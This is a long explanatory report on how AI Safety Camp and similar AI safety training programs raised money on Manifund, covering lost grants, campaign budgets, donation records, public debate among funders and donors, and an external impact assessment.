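# How AI Safety Camp and other AI safety training programs raised money on Manifund

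## How AI Safety Camp lost its grants, and how fundraising on Manifund works

AI Safety Camp is a part-time online program for newcomers to AI safety, the field that tries to keep advanced AI systems from causing catastrophic harm. Participants spend about three months in small teams, each working on one research or advocacy project. Linda Linsefors, who has a doctorate in physics, started the first camp in 2018 and later organised the program with Remmelt Ellen. Robert Kralisch joined them afterwards. People in the field call this kind of work field-building, meaning that it brings in newcomers and trains or connects them rather than doing the research itself.

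For several years the camp relied on grants from a few specialist funders. When those grants stopped, the organisers turned to Manifund, a US charity and website where projects ask for money publicly and donors give and comment under their names or handles. The camp raised about $68,000 there for its 10th edition, $45,000 for the 11th and $40,000 for the 12th (an edition is one run of the camp, and the first was in 2018). Other training programs have also raised money on the site, including MATS, a full-time program that pairs participants with established researchers, and Apart Research, which recruits and trains researchers in many countries. Manifund publishes the proposals, donations and comments, so outsiders can see who paid for these programs and the reasons they gave.

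### The format

Some early camps met in person. The 3rd took place in a Spanish hotel, and the 4th moved online in a hurry when Covid struck. Ellen considers those two the weakest, and both ran on very little money. By the 9th camp, which began in January 2024, the organisers had settled on an online format that depends on research leads. A research lead proposes a project, writes a plan with the organisers' help, recruits a team and works on the project with them.

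Sorting applications used to be the most time-consuming part of running the camp, according to AI Safety Camp, and reviewers often could not tell whether an applicant suited a project that needed particular skills. Now each project lead writes questions specific to the project, interviews the applicants and picks the team. The camp also saves money on venues and flights by running online, and participants can continue a degree or keep a day job.

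The camp also doesn't need senior researchers, who are scarce, to act as mentors. A lead may offer mentorship, but the job is to plan and run one project, which Linsefors thinks is much easier than mentoring people in general. She made this point in the discussion below *This might be the last AI Safety Camp*, an appeal to donors by Remmelt and Linsefors (2024). Ellen posts there under his first name, Remmelt. Inexperienced leads could end up leading inexperienced teams, but Linsefors answers that the organisers insist on a written plan and require leads to do a real share of the work.

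The two organisers choose projects separately. Ellen believes that nobody can make artificial general intelligence safe, and accepts only stop/pause projects, which aim to slow or halt AI development. Linsefors thinks a technical solution is probably possible and handles everything else. She accepts almost any project with a reasonable plan, a believable account of how it could reduce the risk, and no large downside. For the 9th edition, the camp rejected a third of the stop/pause proposals and a fifth of the others. The organisers deliberately set a low bar, which later became a main point of dispute between the camp and its critics.

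When AI Safety Camp's organisers posted their first Manifund proposal, in December 2023, they counted 8 past editions with 74 teams and 251 participants. The 9th edition then drew 130 people into 26 projects, more than half as many participants as all the earlier camps combined. It was the largest camp to date, but it had no money to pay its organisers. Applications to join teams had stayed steady, at 229 for 2022, 219 for 2023 and 222 for 2024.

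### How the grants stopped

The camp's income had always been erratic. Ellen recalled that the organisers got by on little in some years, while in others a large grant would suddenly arrive. The good year was 2021, when the camp received $85,000 from the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), which specialised in small and early-stage projects, and $35,000 from a funder Ellen wrote as "SFP". That most likely means the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), a grantmaking process financed mainly by the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, or a program close to it. The Long-Term Future Fund's *May 2021* (2021) confirms the larger sum, listing $85,000 for a "virtual and physical camp" with a payout date of 2 April 2021.

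The cryptocurrency exchange FTX had been a major source of money for AI safety until it went bankrupt in November 2022, and some of AI Safety Camp's grants had come from FTX money. After a bankruptcy, the people who wind up the company can demand the return of money it paid out beforehand, even from charities that accepted it in good faith (a "clawback"). As a precaution, the camp chose to freeze $255,000 to cover possible clawbacks. That was more than twice the total of its two 2021 grants, and over four times the $58,000 that the organisers later gave as their smallest full budget.

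In June 2023 the organisers froze a year's worth of salary for three staff. The operations coordinator had to leave. Ellen and Linsefors decided to run one more edition, the 9th, as volunteers.

Neither of the earlier funders provided money. Oliver Habryka, one of the LTFF's managers, explained its decision in a comment that another user copied into Remmelt and Linsefors's discussion thread. Habryka had assessed the camp for the fund and recommended against a grant, mainly because few of the proposed research leads and directions appealed to him. He gave no exact date, but thought he had assessed the 2023 online edition. The circumstances of SFF's refusal are less clear. In its December 2023 proposal, AI Safety Camp wrote that a single evaluator had assessed it for both SFF and the LTFF in the previous round. It said he was too busy this time and guessed that most of the projects would not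 interest him much anyway. If that is accurate, the two funders' decisions were not independent, because both relied on the same person's opinion.

The LTFF also raised its funding bar at the end of 2022 because less money was available for projects of this kind, as Bergal (2023) told applicants in *April 2023*. Applications to the fund rose from 35 a month in late 2021 to 90 a month in early 2023. A camp as good as the one in 2021 could have missed the new bar, though Habryka said he thought the research leads had become markedly worse.

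At the end of 2023, the camp had $99,000 left from SFF, which it could spend only on stipends, the small payments that participants and research leads receive for the three months. It had no money to pay the people running the program or to fund a 10th edition. Longterm Wiki's *General support of AI Safety Camp* lists a later SFF award, in 2025, of $90,000 plus a pledge to match up to $110,000 in other donations dollar for dollar.

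The LTFF's managers announced on 11 August 2026 that they were closing it (EA Forum, *Transformative AI Fund*, 2026). Caleb Parikh, who led the fund, explained in the Long-Term Future Fund's *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund at EA Funds* that many other grantmakers now cover AI safety, that the managers had other work that seemed more valuable to them, and that the unusual grants they liked best created legal and reputational risks for their host, the Centre for Effective Altruism. About $2.8 million of the remaining balance is to go to existing applicants and similar projects, and about $0.9 million to a successor, the Transformative AI Fund.

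### What happens in a Manifund fundraiser

Manifund describes its open fundraising as "a Kickstarter for nonprofits", and it works much like the crowdfunding site. Anyone can post a proposal for a project that benefits the public, within the limits of US charity law. The proposal is public from the start and covers the project's goals, its budget, the team's record, other sources of money and the most likely ways the project could fail.

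The applicant then sets a minimum funding amount and a funding goal, which is the full sum the project asks for. If donors together offer at least the minimum before the project's deadline, the project receives the money, even if the total is below the goal. Otherwise, the donors get their pledges back.

For the camp's first campaign, the organisers set a minimum of $28,000. By 24 January 2024, five donors had offered a total of $7,000 on the site, and a private donor had decided to give €5,000 outside it. Remmelt and Linsefors warned that the $7,000 would be "wiped out and returned" unless another $21,000 came in. Donors who pledge early therefore take little risk, because they get their money back if the campaign fails. A pledge made when the total is close to the minimum can release everyone else's money.

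A project that reaches its minimum may still be far short of its funding goal. AI Safety Camp budgeted $7,000 a month for each organiser, so its $28,000 minimum would pay for four months of one person's work. The organisers thought they might manage a bare version of the camp for that sum, helping research leads get started over two and a half months and then leaving them to it. The camp's proposal gave the following costs for the next two funding levels.

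| | Budget version | Normal version |
|---|---|---|
| Organisers | 2 people for 4 months, $56,000 | 3 people for 6 months, $126,000 |
| Software and similar costs | $2,000 | $2,000 |
| Stipends | none | $185,000 |
| Total | $58,000 | $313,000 |

The normal version's budget includes stipends of $1,500 for each of 40 research leads and $1,000 for each of 125 team members. These stipends make up well over half of the total, so a camp that pays its participants costs several times as much as one that does not. If they raised an amount between the budgets for two versions, the organisers promised to run a camp somewhere between the two. They also offered to earmark a gift for any purpose the donor chose.

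Before a project receives money, the applicant must sign a grant agreement and Manifund must approve the project. In its 2023 launch post for regranting, Manifund described this check as a test of whether a grant is legitimate, legal and in line with the charity's mission. Once Manifund approves the project, the money goes to the recipient's account on the site, and the recipient can withdraw it. Approval does not guarantee that the research is good. When Austin Chen, the charity's co-founder, approved the camp's first campaign, his public note called the proposal "a pretty compelling writeup" and added that a few people he trusted were vouching for the organisers. The note is evidence only of his favourable impression after reading the proposal and asking around.

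The comments stay on the project's page next to the proposal. On AI Safety Camp's page, donors explain in a line or two why they gave, Ellen thanks several of them by handle, and one visitor points prospective donors to an older, more critical discussion of another of Ellen's projects. Most of the donors' remarks are warm, and few discuss the camp's results. Isaak Freeman, an early donor, wrote that he was giving "without any in-depth evaluation". People who decided against giving had less reason to comment, so the comments on a project's page tend to be favourable.

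Manifund keeps 5% of donations to pay for its operations. It prefers this fee to a separate fundraiser because the fee tests whether donors find the service worth its cost.

### Regrantors

Some of the money on Manifund comes from regrantors, who give away budgets put up by other donors. A regrantor chooses the recipients alone and normally writes down a reason for each grant, which ordinary donors don't have to do. The budget can go only to grants, so a regrantor who backs a training program has passed over other projects that the same money could have funded, whereas an ordinary donor might otherwise have spent the money on themselves. A regrantor's $1,000 is therefore somewhat better evidence than an ordinary donor's of how a project compares with its rivals, provided the regrantor actually looked at the rivals.

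Manifund took the model from the FTX Future Fund, the exchange's grantmaking arm, which had given out about $100 million in six months before FTX collapsed. Manifund began its version in 2023 with 14 unpaid regrantors, budgets of $50,000 to $400,000 each, and $1.5 million from one anonymous donor. One commenter objected that a $50,000 budget had gone to a young employee who was Chen's partner. Chen replied that the two of them, who each had a budget, needed to make grants themselves to build a good tool for grantmaking. Manifund's current rules allow regrantors to fund their own projects, though the charity looks at those more closely. It can veto any grant but says it will "strongly defer" to the regrantor's judgement.

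Many regrantors work in AI safety themselves. The 2025 group that Manifund announced, each with a budget of at least $100,000, included Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind and Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, a former AI Safety Camp participant. The scheme is meant to use such people's inside knowledge of the field, but they also know many of the applicants.

By mid-2026, regrantors had given about $5.1 million to 201 projects in 331 grants, according to Manifund's *Where regrantors give*. The average grant was roughly $15,000, but single grants ranged from $50 to $200,000 in the cycle that began in spring 2025. By late November 2026, Manifund's front page listed $5.64 million in regranting and $18 million paid to 520 projects by all routes, so well over half of the money projects have raised on the site came from sources other than regrantors' budgets.

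## What the payment records show about the camp's three fundraisers

AI Safety Camp received $153,938 in 65 gifts through Manifund between early 2024 and late November 2026. All of it went to Remmelt Ellen's account. His public profile lists the amount and rough date of each gift and withdrawal, but not the donors' names. The list looks complete, because the gifts minus the withdrawals equal the $13,021 still in the account. It contains no deduction for Manifund's 5% fee.

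The camp raised less each time, and from fewer gifts.

| | 10th edition | 11th edition | 12th edition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum funding | $28,000 | $15,000 | $20,000 |
| Largest sum asked for | $313,000 | $300,000 | $90,000 |
| Raised by November 2026 | $68,463 | $45,185 | $40,290 |
| Number of gifts | 35 | 25 | 5 |
| Median gift | $250 | $100 | $90 |
| Largest gifts | $15,000 and $15,000 | $20,000 and $12,020 | $40,000 |

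### The 10th edition

The first campaign opened in December 2023. On 24 January 2024 it was still $21,000 short of its minimum, and Ellen and Linda Linsefors warned publicly that this might be the last camp. Ellen later recalled that they also asked Manifund's staff for two more weeks "in order to not get cancelled".

The money then arrived quickly. Ellen's first withdrawal, of $48,257, equals the sum of the 17 earliest gifts. Two of those gifts were for $15,000 each. Pledges made by 24 January totaled only $7,000, so both donors must have committed those sums after the warning. By the second withdrawal, seven more gifts had brought the total to $57,367, $633 short of the $58,000 budget for a bare program in Manifund's *10th edition of AI Safety Camp*. Another 11 gifts, worth $11,096, arrived over about the next year.

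In mid-2024 the organisers found a second source of money. Ellen announced that they now had enough for back pay and the 10th edition's salaries, with some left for stipends and a trial organiser, but he didn't say where the money came from. It could have been the $255,000 that the camp had frozen after FTX's bankruptcy, though Ellen didn't mention that reserve. Linsefors, in *AISC9 has ended and there will be an AISC10*, described the fund for participants' stipends as empty or very close to it, and said that people from low- and middle-income countries would get priority if donors refilled it.

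The 10th edition ran from January to April 2025, according to the organisers' announcement, *AI Safety Camp 10*. Ellen reported in *11th edition of AI Safety Camp* that it drew 405 applications for 32 projects, 65% more applications than the year before. That implies about 245 applications the year before, slightly more than the 222 the camp had reported earlier, so the two counts may not cover quite the same thing. He gave no number of participants, but if each project had five people, as in the 9th edition, about 160 people took part.

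Ellen's final report put the cost of the edition at $189,000:

- $110,000 for the salaries of three organisers
- $76,000 for stipends, which went to research leads and low-income participants
- $2,000 for reimbursing teams
- $1,000 for software

The result fell between the bare and normal versions in the original proposal. The organisers spent 87% of what the $313,000 budget allowed for salaries but only 41% of what it allowed for stipends.

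The Manifund gifts would cover 36% of the $189,000. When Ellen opened the next fundraiser, he listed the camp's income over the previous 12 months as $65,500 from Manifund, $7,500 from other private donors and $30,000 in speculation grants from SFF. SFF awards speculation grants to applicants before it finishes its main evaluation. SFF gave the camp nothing in that year's main evaluation. Ellen received feedback that SFF had about 100 projects to consider and that money had become tighter across the field.

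Those three sources add up to $103,000, so at least $86,000 of the 10th edition's costs came from somewhere else, presumably from the funds the organisers had found in mid-2024. Manifund's donors therefore didn't pay for most of the edition, but they gave when the organisers had no other money and were about to take other jobs. Ellen thanked them for "giving us the mental and financial space to start preparing".

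### The 11th edition

For the next fundraiser, in the winter of 2024–25, Ellen told donors what the camp would do at each of four totals.

| Total raised | What the camp would do |
|---|---|
| $15,000 | Support 10 projects without running a full program |
| $40,000 | Run the 11th edition with 25 projects and two organisers |
| $70,000 | Add a third organiser and host 35 projects |
| $300,000 | Pay stipends and host 40 projects |

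The two lower tiers relied on an estimated $21,000 left over from earlier camps. With that surplus, raising $15,000 would give Ellen and Robert Kralisch a basic income of $18,000 each, and raising $40,000 would give them $30,500 each. The three organisers of the 10th edition had averaged nearly $37,000. Linsefors was taking a break from organising, and the camp could not afford to replace her if it raised less than $70,000.

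The step from $70,000 to $300,000 is by far the largest, but it adds only five projects because nearly all the extra money is for stipends. Ellen would have paid research leads first, then team members in low-income countries, then everyone else. He offered stipends only to people who said the money would help their work.

This campaign also came close to failing. Shortly before its deadline of 1 February 2025, it had about $6,000, less than half its minimum. The organisers again told donors that they would probably move on to other work if it failed, and that reassembling the team later would be much harder.

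The 17 smaller gifts from this stage of the campaign add up to $7,980. A gift of $12,020 raised the total to exactly $20,000, and a gift of $20,000 raised it to exactly $40,000, the price of a full edition. At least one donor was evidently topping up the total to a round number, and the donor of the last $20,000 may have wanted to be sure that the edition would go ahead. The same person could have made both gifts. Later gifts added $5,185, including a single payment of $5,000 in late 2025.

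The camp ended up with slightly more than the 25 projects it had committed to at $40,000. According to AI Safety Camp, Ellen doubled the number of stop/pause projects to 10, and Kralisch accepted 19 of the 31 proposals he assessed. He therefore turned down 39%, whereas Linsefors had turned down a fifth of hers for the 9th edition. The Applied Cognitive Oversight Tracker's *AI Safety Camp 11 (AISC11)*, an entry on a small events site, lists 27 public projects and dates of 10 January to 27 April 2026, with participants working 10 hours a week. The organisers' announcement, *AI Safety Camp 11*, gives the same months.

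The 11th edition did take place. Erik Leklem, a participant who was leaving a US government career in national security, wrote on Manifund at the time that he was on a team working on how to design mass movements for safe AI. The camp's fundraising pages don't give that edition's total number of applicants or participants, so outsiders can't tell whether demand kept growing after the jump to 405 applications.

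### SFF's award and the matching money

By the time the 11th edition began, the camp had a much larger backer than anyone on Manifund. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) confirms the award of $200,000, including the $110,000 matching pledge. The remaining $90,000 did not depend on other donors and included a $20,000 speculation grant that SFF had already awarded. That $90,000 was almost exactly twice what the camp raised on Manifund for the 11th edition.

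AI Safety Camp told donors that a matching pledge of this size "demonstrates their confidence" in the program. SFF's twelve evaluators worked in three groups, and its figures show that the whole $200,000 came from one of them, the three-person Freedom Track. The other two groups recommended nothing for the camp. SFF also gave a share of the money to a simulated evaluator that averaged all twelve people's estimates, and it allocated nothing to the camp either. SFF designed the process to favour projects that at least one evaluator is excited about, so an award like this is normal, but it doesn't mean that most of the evaluators wanted to fund the camp.

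One of the three was the writer Zvi Mowshowitz, whose praise the camp quotes at the top of its fundraising pages. He is the most likely to have pushed for the award, though SFF's announcement doesn't break down a group's recommendation by person. Applicants who agreed to take some of their money as a matching pledge also got a boost in the evaluation.

Only donations that the camp received by 31 March 2026 qualified for the match. The camp explained that SFF would hold any unclaimed match money for a while and then spend it elsewhere. A $1,000 donation would therefore bring the camp $2,000, but the second $1,000 would come out of some other project's future funding.

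The camp first sought matched donations on Every.org, a donation site, where it raised $20,000. Two donors gave $15,000 of this for stop/pause projects, and a third gave $5,000 for any purpose. For the 11th edition, the camp planned to spend the matching money on stipends for people with low incomes, team reimbursements and a $10,000 salary raise.

### The 12th edition

When the camp returned to Manifund in January 2026, the available match had fallen from $110,000 to $90,000, which fits the $20,000 raised on Every.org. Ellen's fundraiser, *12th Edition of AI Safety Camp*, had a minimum of $20,000, a goal of $90,000 and a closing date of 6 March. It had raised $0 with 41 days left.

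Ellen said the first $126,000 would cover the organisers' salaries and up to $1,000 per project for tools and computing. Further money, up to $180,000, would let the camp plan further ahead and look for another organiser. The goal of $90,000 is half of $180,000, so her figures appear to include the matching money.

A single donor then gave $40,000. The camp's appeal later listed $50,000 in remaining matching funds, $40,000 less than before, so SFF very probably matched the gift, although neither the fund nor the camp has published a confirmation. To have a gift matched, each donor had to send the camp a receipt and agree to let SFF contact them. If SFF did match it, the campaign brought in about $80,000, $46,000 less than the top of the first spending level.

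Only four more gifts, worth $290 in total, followed on Manifund. If the camp claimed any significant part of the last $50,000 before the end of March, it used donations made elsewhere.

*AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (Larkin, 2026) lists team applications for the 12th edition as open from 13 to 29 November 2026. The two previous editions started in January after similar application periods, so the teams will probably begin work in January 2027.

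### How much depended on a few gifts

The two $15,000 gifts made up 44% of the money raised for the 10th edition. Four gifts made up 91% of the total for the 11th, and one gift made up 99% for the 12th. Across all three fundraisers, the five largest gifts made up two-thirds of the money. More than half of the 65 gifts were for $100 or less, and together they came to $1,926, or just over 1% of the money raised.

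These figures count each gift separately, so the largest donors' share could be even higher if some of them gave more than once. The 11th edition's page lists Lucius Bushnaq as having donated $5,500, but no single payment has that value. He must have given at least twice, most likely $500 during the campaign and the $5,000 that arrived in late 2025.

None of the three campaigns would have reached its minimum without its largest donors. The first needed $28,000. Before Ellen's first withdrawal, it had two gifts of $15,000 and $18,257 from other gifts, so either $15,000 gift would have been enough. The second needed $15,000 and had $7,980 from everyone except its two largest donors, either of whom could have made up the difference. The third needed $20,000, and its small donors gave $290. Other people might have given more if the large donors had not given, since a public countdown puts pressure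 on anyone who is undecided. Even so, whether the small donors' pledges reached the camp depended each time on one or two people who could give much more.

The $40,000 in the most recent campaign did not come from a regranting budget, and neither did the $5,000 from late 2025. Manifund's index of regrants lists 146 grants between April 2025 and June 2026, and none went to the camp. The large donors to the earlier campaigns could in principle have been regrantors.

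Those 146 grants all date from after the 10th edition's fundraiser and the two largest gifts to the 11th, so they don't show where the earlier money came from. Some of it may have been regranted. The index lists Isaak Freeman, an early donor to the 10th edition, as a regrantor, and he called his contribution a "seed grant". Austin Chen, another regrantor, gave $1,000 to the 11th, which could have come from his regranting budget or his own money.

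Regrantors spent about $2.0 million of their $2.1 million during those 15 months, including some on other training programs. They could have supported the camp but funded other projects instead, which counts slightly against it. But regrantors don't record why they pass over a project, and they may never have considered the camp. The camp also seemed to need money less than before, because it had SFF's award and a single donor had already brought the 12th edition's fundraiser to twice its minimum.

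## What funders, donors and organisers argued, and what the evaluations found

Most of the argument about the camp took place in public comments under its fundraising appeals of January 2024 and January 2025. The commenters included funders who had turned the camp down, alumni, and people who donated despite their doubts.

### Project quality

Oliver Habryka, who advised the LTFF against a grant, felt good about its past grants to the early camps, according to the comment copied under Remmelt and Linsefors's appeal. But the new format depended more on research leads, so he assessed the proposed leads and their teams directly. He considered funding only the teams that excited him, but there were too few. He also thought the leads had got worse, so he wouldn't assume that the camp would do as well as before. He named no projects and didn't say what was wrong with them, so his judgement is hard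 for others to check.

Linda Linsefors answered Habryka a year later on Ellen's fundraising page for the 11th edition. She explained that the bar can stay low because the format can grow and projects don't have to compete for places. She was not surprised that someone could dislike most of the list, but expected people to disagree about which projects were useless. She thought the low bar also let in the few projects Habryka liked. That is a fair defence of a mixed list, but it doesn't address his claim that the leads had got worse. Linsefors admitted she didn't know whether the new format produced projects he liked less or he had started judging the camp differently.

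A low bar can also waste participants' time. Linsefors answered that participants are adults, and that each project plan must tell them enough to decide for themselves. One participant in the 8th edition had told the organisers they regretted joining because they could have learned more elsewhere, but Linsefors thought many others would learn more from a mediocre project than on their own.

Chris Leong, who took part in 2020 and later led a project, donated and praised the camp at length but wanted stricter filtering. Leong argued that newcomers can't easily judge which projects are worthwhile, and that they would learn to think about impact if every project needed a strong account of how it would help. Linsefors replied that the camp already requires an account that makes sense, so the two differed mainly over how strong it has to be. In AI Safety Camp's December 2023 proposal, the organisers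 had already listed "not being selective enough" as a possible way to fail, explaining that as volunteers they had to settle for good enough. Robert Kralisch rejected a higher share of proposals for the 11th edition, which suggests the filter has become stricter since then, though he may simply have received weaker proposals.

### Whether MATS makes the camp redundant

Commenting on the January 2024 appeal, Thomas Kwa thought there was a more than 30% chance that funders had a good reason for declining. He wrote that MATS had improved steadily for two years and was now more prestigious, and that some people were going straight into residencies at AI companies. He therefore thought the camp probably didn't attract the best applicants. He also found that all but two of the papers on the camp's list dated from 2021 or earlier, and that the two later ones had appeared in a second-tier journal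 and a conference workshop.

Lucius Bushnaq, a former participant who works at Apollo Research, pointed out that the list had only eight papers. It had six from the four years to 2021 and two from the next two years. That is a fall from 1.5 papers a year to one, which means little with numbers this small. Linsefors said that most of the camp's value comes from the skills participants gain, which show up in work they publish later. Kwa agreed that alumni's later research was the right thing to count, but he didn't have time to count it.

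Linsefors argued that anyone who thinks only programs like MATS are worth running must believe both that only top talent matters and that MATS never rejects anyone worth accepting. She wasn't sure the first belief was wrong, but she found the second absurd and noted that some camp participants had later got into MATS. Ryan Kidd of MATS gave her some support in his comment on *Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp (Arb Research)*, by Holton and Yagudin (2024), saying that MATS accepted about 15% of applicants and that many of those it rejected were already very capable. Tristan Williams, who led a camp project, thought he would have lacked the experience to lead one at SPAR, another part-time program. He said the camp had judged his application largely on the idea.

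Marius Hobbhahn, who had attended both programs, rated the camp less valuable than MATS and the camp's projects lower in quality, but guessed that the camp was about 50 times cheaper. He said he had not researched the cost. Linsefors took him to mean the cost per participant. She put it at $600 to $3,000 for the camp and guessed $50,000 for MATS, which makes the camp 17 to 83 times cheaper. If Hobbhahn was right, the camp is better value only if a MATS place does less than 50 times as much good as a camp place, which nobody in the discussion had measured.

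### The stop/pause projects and Ellen's public positions

Austin Chen gave $1,000 to the 11th edition and explained on Ellen's page why he wasn't giving more. One reason was that he disliked the polarisation he thought the stop/pause projects caused. He said that if he had to choose a side, he might well favour reaching artificial general intelligence sooner.

Ellen replied that the camp had only about five such projects and about five times as many others. He said he was most excited about hosting more of them. He worried about technical projects that assumed large AI systems were easy to make safe, because companies could use the results to make dangerous systems look safe. He added that some alumni had gone to OpenAI and DeepMind, which "would be a reason not to donate to us".

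Linsefors agreed that AI development has to slow down, and listing the stop/pause projects first on the camp's website was her idea. Chen's objection therefore applied to the whole camp, not only to Ellen's part of it.

Peter Barnett, a participant in 2021, was more worried that advocacy would be done badly. Three of the four stop/pause projects in the 2024 edition involved communication or politics, and he feared they would make people in AI safety look "crazy, uninformed, or careless". He also worried that newcomers might not realise how unusual Ellen's views were. Ellen replied that he had kept the projects narrow. For example, one would assess possible messaging campaigns aimed at Congress but not run them. Barnett remained fairly worried, though he thought the camp probably did good overall.

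Other critics objected to Ellen's judgement. He had shared essays by Forrest Landry, who argues that nobody can control artificial general intelligence, and Kwa was 90% sure that the essays were crankery. Ellen apologised for sharing unpolished pieces but stood by the argument. Bushnaq shared Kwa's low opinion of the material, but said that Ellen had also been posting it during Bushnaq's own camp and the program was still fantastic.

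In January 2025, one commenter gave Ellen's conduct as the main reason for not supporting the camp, and said they would otherwise have considered covering the whole shortfall. The commenter had also heard several people hesitate to apply because of Ellen. Linsefors answered that Ellen handled only logistics for projects outside his own area and had never accepted a project she would have rejected. She also credited him with keeping the camp running while other organisers came and went. Applications had just risen by 65%, so his reputation was evidently not deterring many people, though it could still have put off some of the strongest applicants.

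That same month, a former participant who had founded AI safety groups in Hungary published a critique on a blog about field-building. The writer thought the camp had an excellent record and blamed its funding trouble on how it presented and organised itself. Donors who wanted to pay for technical research but not advocacy, or the reverse, had no separate budget to support, though the camp did accept earmarked gifts. Ellen replied that separate fundraising would split the organisers into factions and could leave them with unequal pay, and that each organiser spent at least half their time on work for the whole program.

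The writer also guessed that Ellen's public stances made it politically impossible for Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work, to fund the camp. The head of the Open Philanthropy team that had evaluated the camp denied this, saying that the camp leaders' part in protests had played no role in the decision to decline. The official did not give the actual reason.

The critique also called the stipends unnecessary, since SPAR had managed without them. John Salter, commenting on *We don't want to post again*, an appeal by Remmelt (2025), suspected that stipends made up more than 80% of the costs and brought less than 20% of the benefit. Linsefors put their share of the full $300,000 budget at 76%. For the 10th edition, the camp offered $1,000 each to 42 participants from low-income countries and turned down 81 other requests. Leong had found that a stipend eased money worries and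 left more attention for the project. But the camp planned to pay stipends only if it raised far more than donors ever gave on Manifund, so dropping them would not have closed the gap in the organisers' salaries, though it might have made the goal look less daunting. One commenter suspected that a $300,000 target led small donors to think their gifts made no difference.

Some of the trouble came from poor explanation. Linsefors wrote *Theory of Change for AI Safety Camp* after someone in a private discussion of the fundraiser pointed out that the camp had never made clear how it expected to do good.

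### Whether other funders' refusals are evidence

Chen was "quite confused" that other donors weren't more excited about the camp. He wondered whether its quality had dropped, as Habryka said, or the camp was just bad at fundraising. Bushnaq leaned towards bad fundraising. He said the usual funders had doubted the camp since before its first edition, when most people told the organisers that training programs for AI safety were unnecessary. He thought these funders had repeatedly been wrong in the same direction, and was inclined to ignore them.

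Bushnaq's argument holds only if the camp's results were good, which the sceptics doubted. A better reason to give the refusals little weight is that the LTFF's and SFF's may reflect one person's opinion, and SFF made the camp a large award in 2025 with Ellen still in charge. Open Philanthropy's refusal looks like a separate judgement, but donors can't learn much from it without knowing the reasons.

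The critique's writer had met dozens of people at conferences who thought the camp was great but rated it somewhat lower because nobody was funding it. If every donor reasons this way, one evaluator's opinion can count dozens of times, and each new refusal makes the camp look worse. Manifund's minimum funding rule protects cautious donors' money but gives them no new information. A donor named Jason, who like Chen was puzzled, offered $500 partly because the pledge would take effect only if others put in about 30 times as much.

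Some people gave anyway. Isaak Freeman hadn't evaluated the camp in depth but gave early to draw attention to the fundraiser. Chen said he didn't know the organisers or many past participants and was relying mostly on what he had read online. He described his $1,000 as a reward for past good work, which would make a later drop in quality matter less.

Bushnaq gave €5,000 privately in January 2024, when he considered the lack of funding "insane", and $5,500 on Manifund for the 11th edition. He knew the camp first-hand and thought that without it he would have started working in AI safety at least a year later, and perhaps not at all. His gifts are stronger evidence than Freeman's or Chen's, but they come from someone the camp helped unusually well.

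### The Arb Research assessment

The camp's organisers paid Arb Research $10,000 to assess its impact. Sam Holton and Misha Yagudin published the results on 23 January 2024, the day before the organisers' public appeal. They disclosed that Arb's two directors, Yagudin and Gavin Leech, were camp alumni. The camp counts Arb among the organisations that grew out of it, and the assessment presents Leech as a typical researcher the camp produced. Holton, the main evaluator, had no connection with the camp, but Arb's directors and the camp's organisers could comment on a draft. Ellen himself advised readers to be somewhat sceptical of the findings.

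Holton and Yagudin wanted to know the camp's counterfactual impact, meaning how many participants became AI safety researchers who would not otherwise have done so. They surveyed participants from all the camps and got 24 replies, a response rate of about 10%. They also looked up the careers of 101 people from the 4th, 5th and 6th camps.

| Measure | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Published on AI or AI safety only after the camp | 21 of 101 | 20.8% |
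| Of those, plausibly changed career because of it | 8 of 101 | 7.9% |
| Survey respondents who called the camp pivotal | 4 of 24 | 16.7% |
| The same four, if it converted no one who didn't reply | 4 of 249 | 1.6% |

They narrowed the 21 people to eight by removing those who already had research experience in AI or a related field. They trusted the 7.9% figure most and estimated a range of 5% to 10%, with 70% confidence. With only eight cases, sampling error alone gives a range of roughly 4% to 15%.

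Arb assumed 100 participants a year and a budget of $60,000 to $300,000. That gives a cost of $6,000 to $60,000 per new researcher, and Arb's headline range of $12,000 to $30,000 comes from the middle of that range. The 10th edition cost $189,000 and had about 160 participants, which would give $12,000 to $24,000 at the same conversion rates. At the survey's lowest rate, 1.6%, Arb's assumed budgets would give about $37,000 to $187,000.

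The weakest step is estimating what participants would have done without the camp. Holton and Yagudin had no comparison group, so they judged from each person's record whether the camp had plausibly changed their path. They acknowledged that the camp draws people who are already interested in AI safety, and that some of the eight might have become researchers anyway. Tracking applicants whom the camp narrowly rejected would be a better test.

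Arb's main estimate also doesn't count the benefit of people starting AI safety work sooner. Kidd said that much of MATS's value comes from helping people become competent researchers sooner, even if they would have entered the field anyway. The camp's alumni describe the same effect. JJ Hepburn, who later helped organise the 4th camp, said it brought forward his full-time work in AI safety by at least 18 months.

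The assessment also couldn't settle the dispute with Habryka, because the three camps it tracked all took place before the one he reviewed. Jan Kulveit objected that the camps differed too much in format, leadership and participants for Arb to evaluate them together. Leech replied that the main estimate used only the online camps, but agreed that it probably didn't generalise.

Holton and Yagudin compared the camp's cost per researcher with the $53,000 a year that the LTFF typically paid people to build their skills, and with the cost of funding a researcher for a year, about $80,000. They tentatively concluded that creating a new researcher was slightly more valuable than funding a typical project. But they warned that more researchers won't advance the field if money is the bottleneck. A year later, Ellen's fundraising page said that the bottlenecks had shifted to funding salaries and managing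 organisations, which weakens the case for paying to produce more newcomers.

They did not assess the quality of anyone's research. In the comments, Holton made a rough adjustment for quality and estimated 333 research years per $1 million. Joel Becker questioned the assumptions, and within half an hour Holton had cut the estimate to about 75.

### The camp's own counts

The camp tells donors that its alumni have taken 43 jobs in AI safety and founded 10 organisations, and that projects started there later received $1.4 million in grants. The employers listed on Ellen's page account for 29 jobs and at least 16 founders, so the camp's figure of 43 jobs apparently includes most of the founders. Alumni founded 10 of the listed organisations, but the camp names only three as having grown out of conversations there: Arb Research, AI Safety Support and AI Standards Lab.

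Two projects received almost two-thirds of the grant money. A project on policy proposals for high-risk AI received $594,000, and Ellen's own work on whether artificial general intelligence is controllable received $305,000. SFF, which also funds the camp, supplied a little over half of the total, so these grants are only partly an independent endorsement.

These counts include everything alumni achieved, whether or not they needed the camp to do it. Several programs can also count the same person. One commenter on Arb's assessment started at the camp, then took an introductory course, attended MATS twice and won a grant for independent research.

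Testimonials have a similar weakness, because most people who write them under a fundraiser were helped by the program, and even they can only guess what they would have done without it. Salter asked the organisers what participants would have been doing without the camp. Williams reported that two members of his team had switched their focus to AI safety, but said he had "no idea" of the counterfactual impact.

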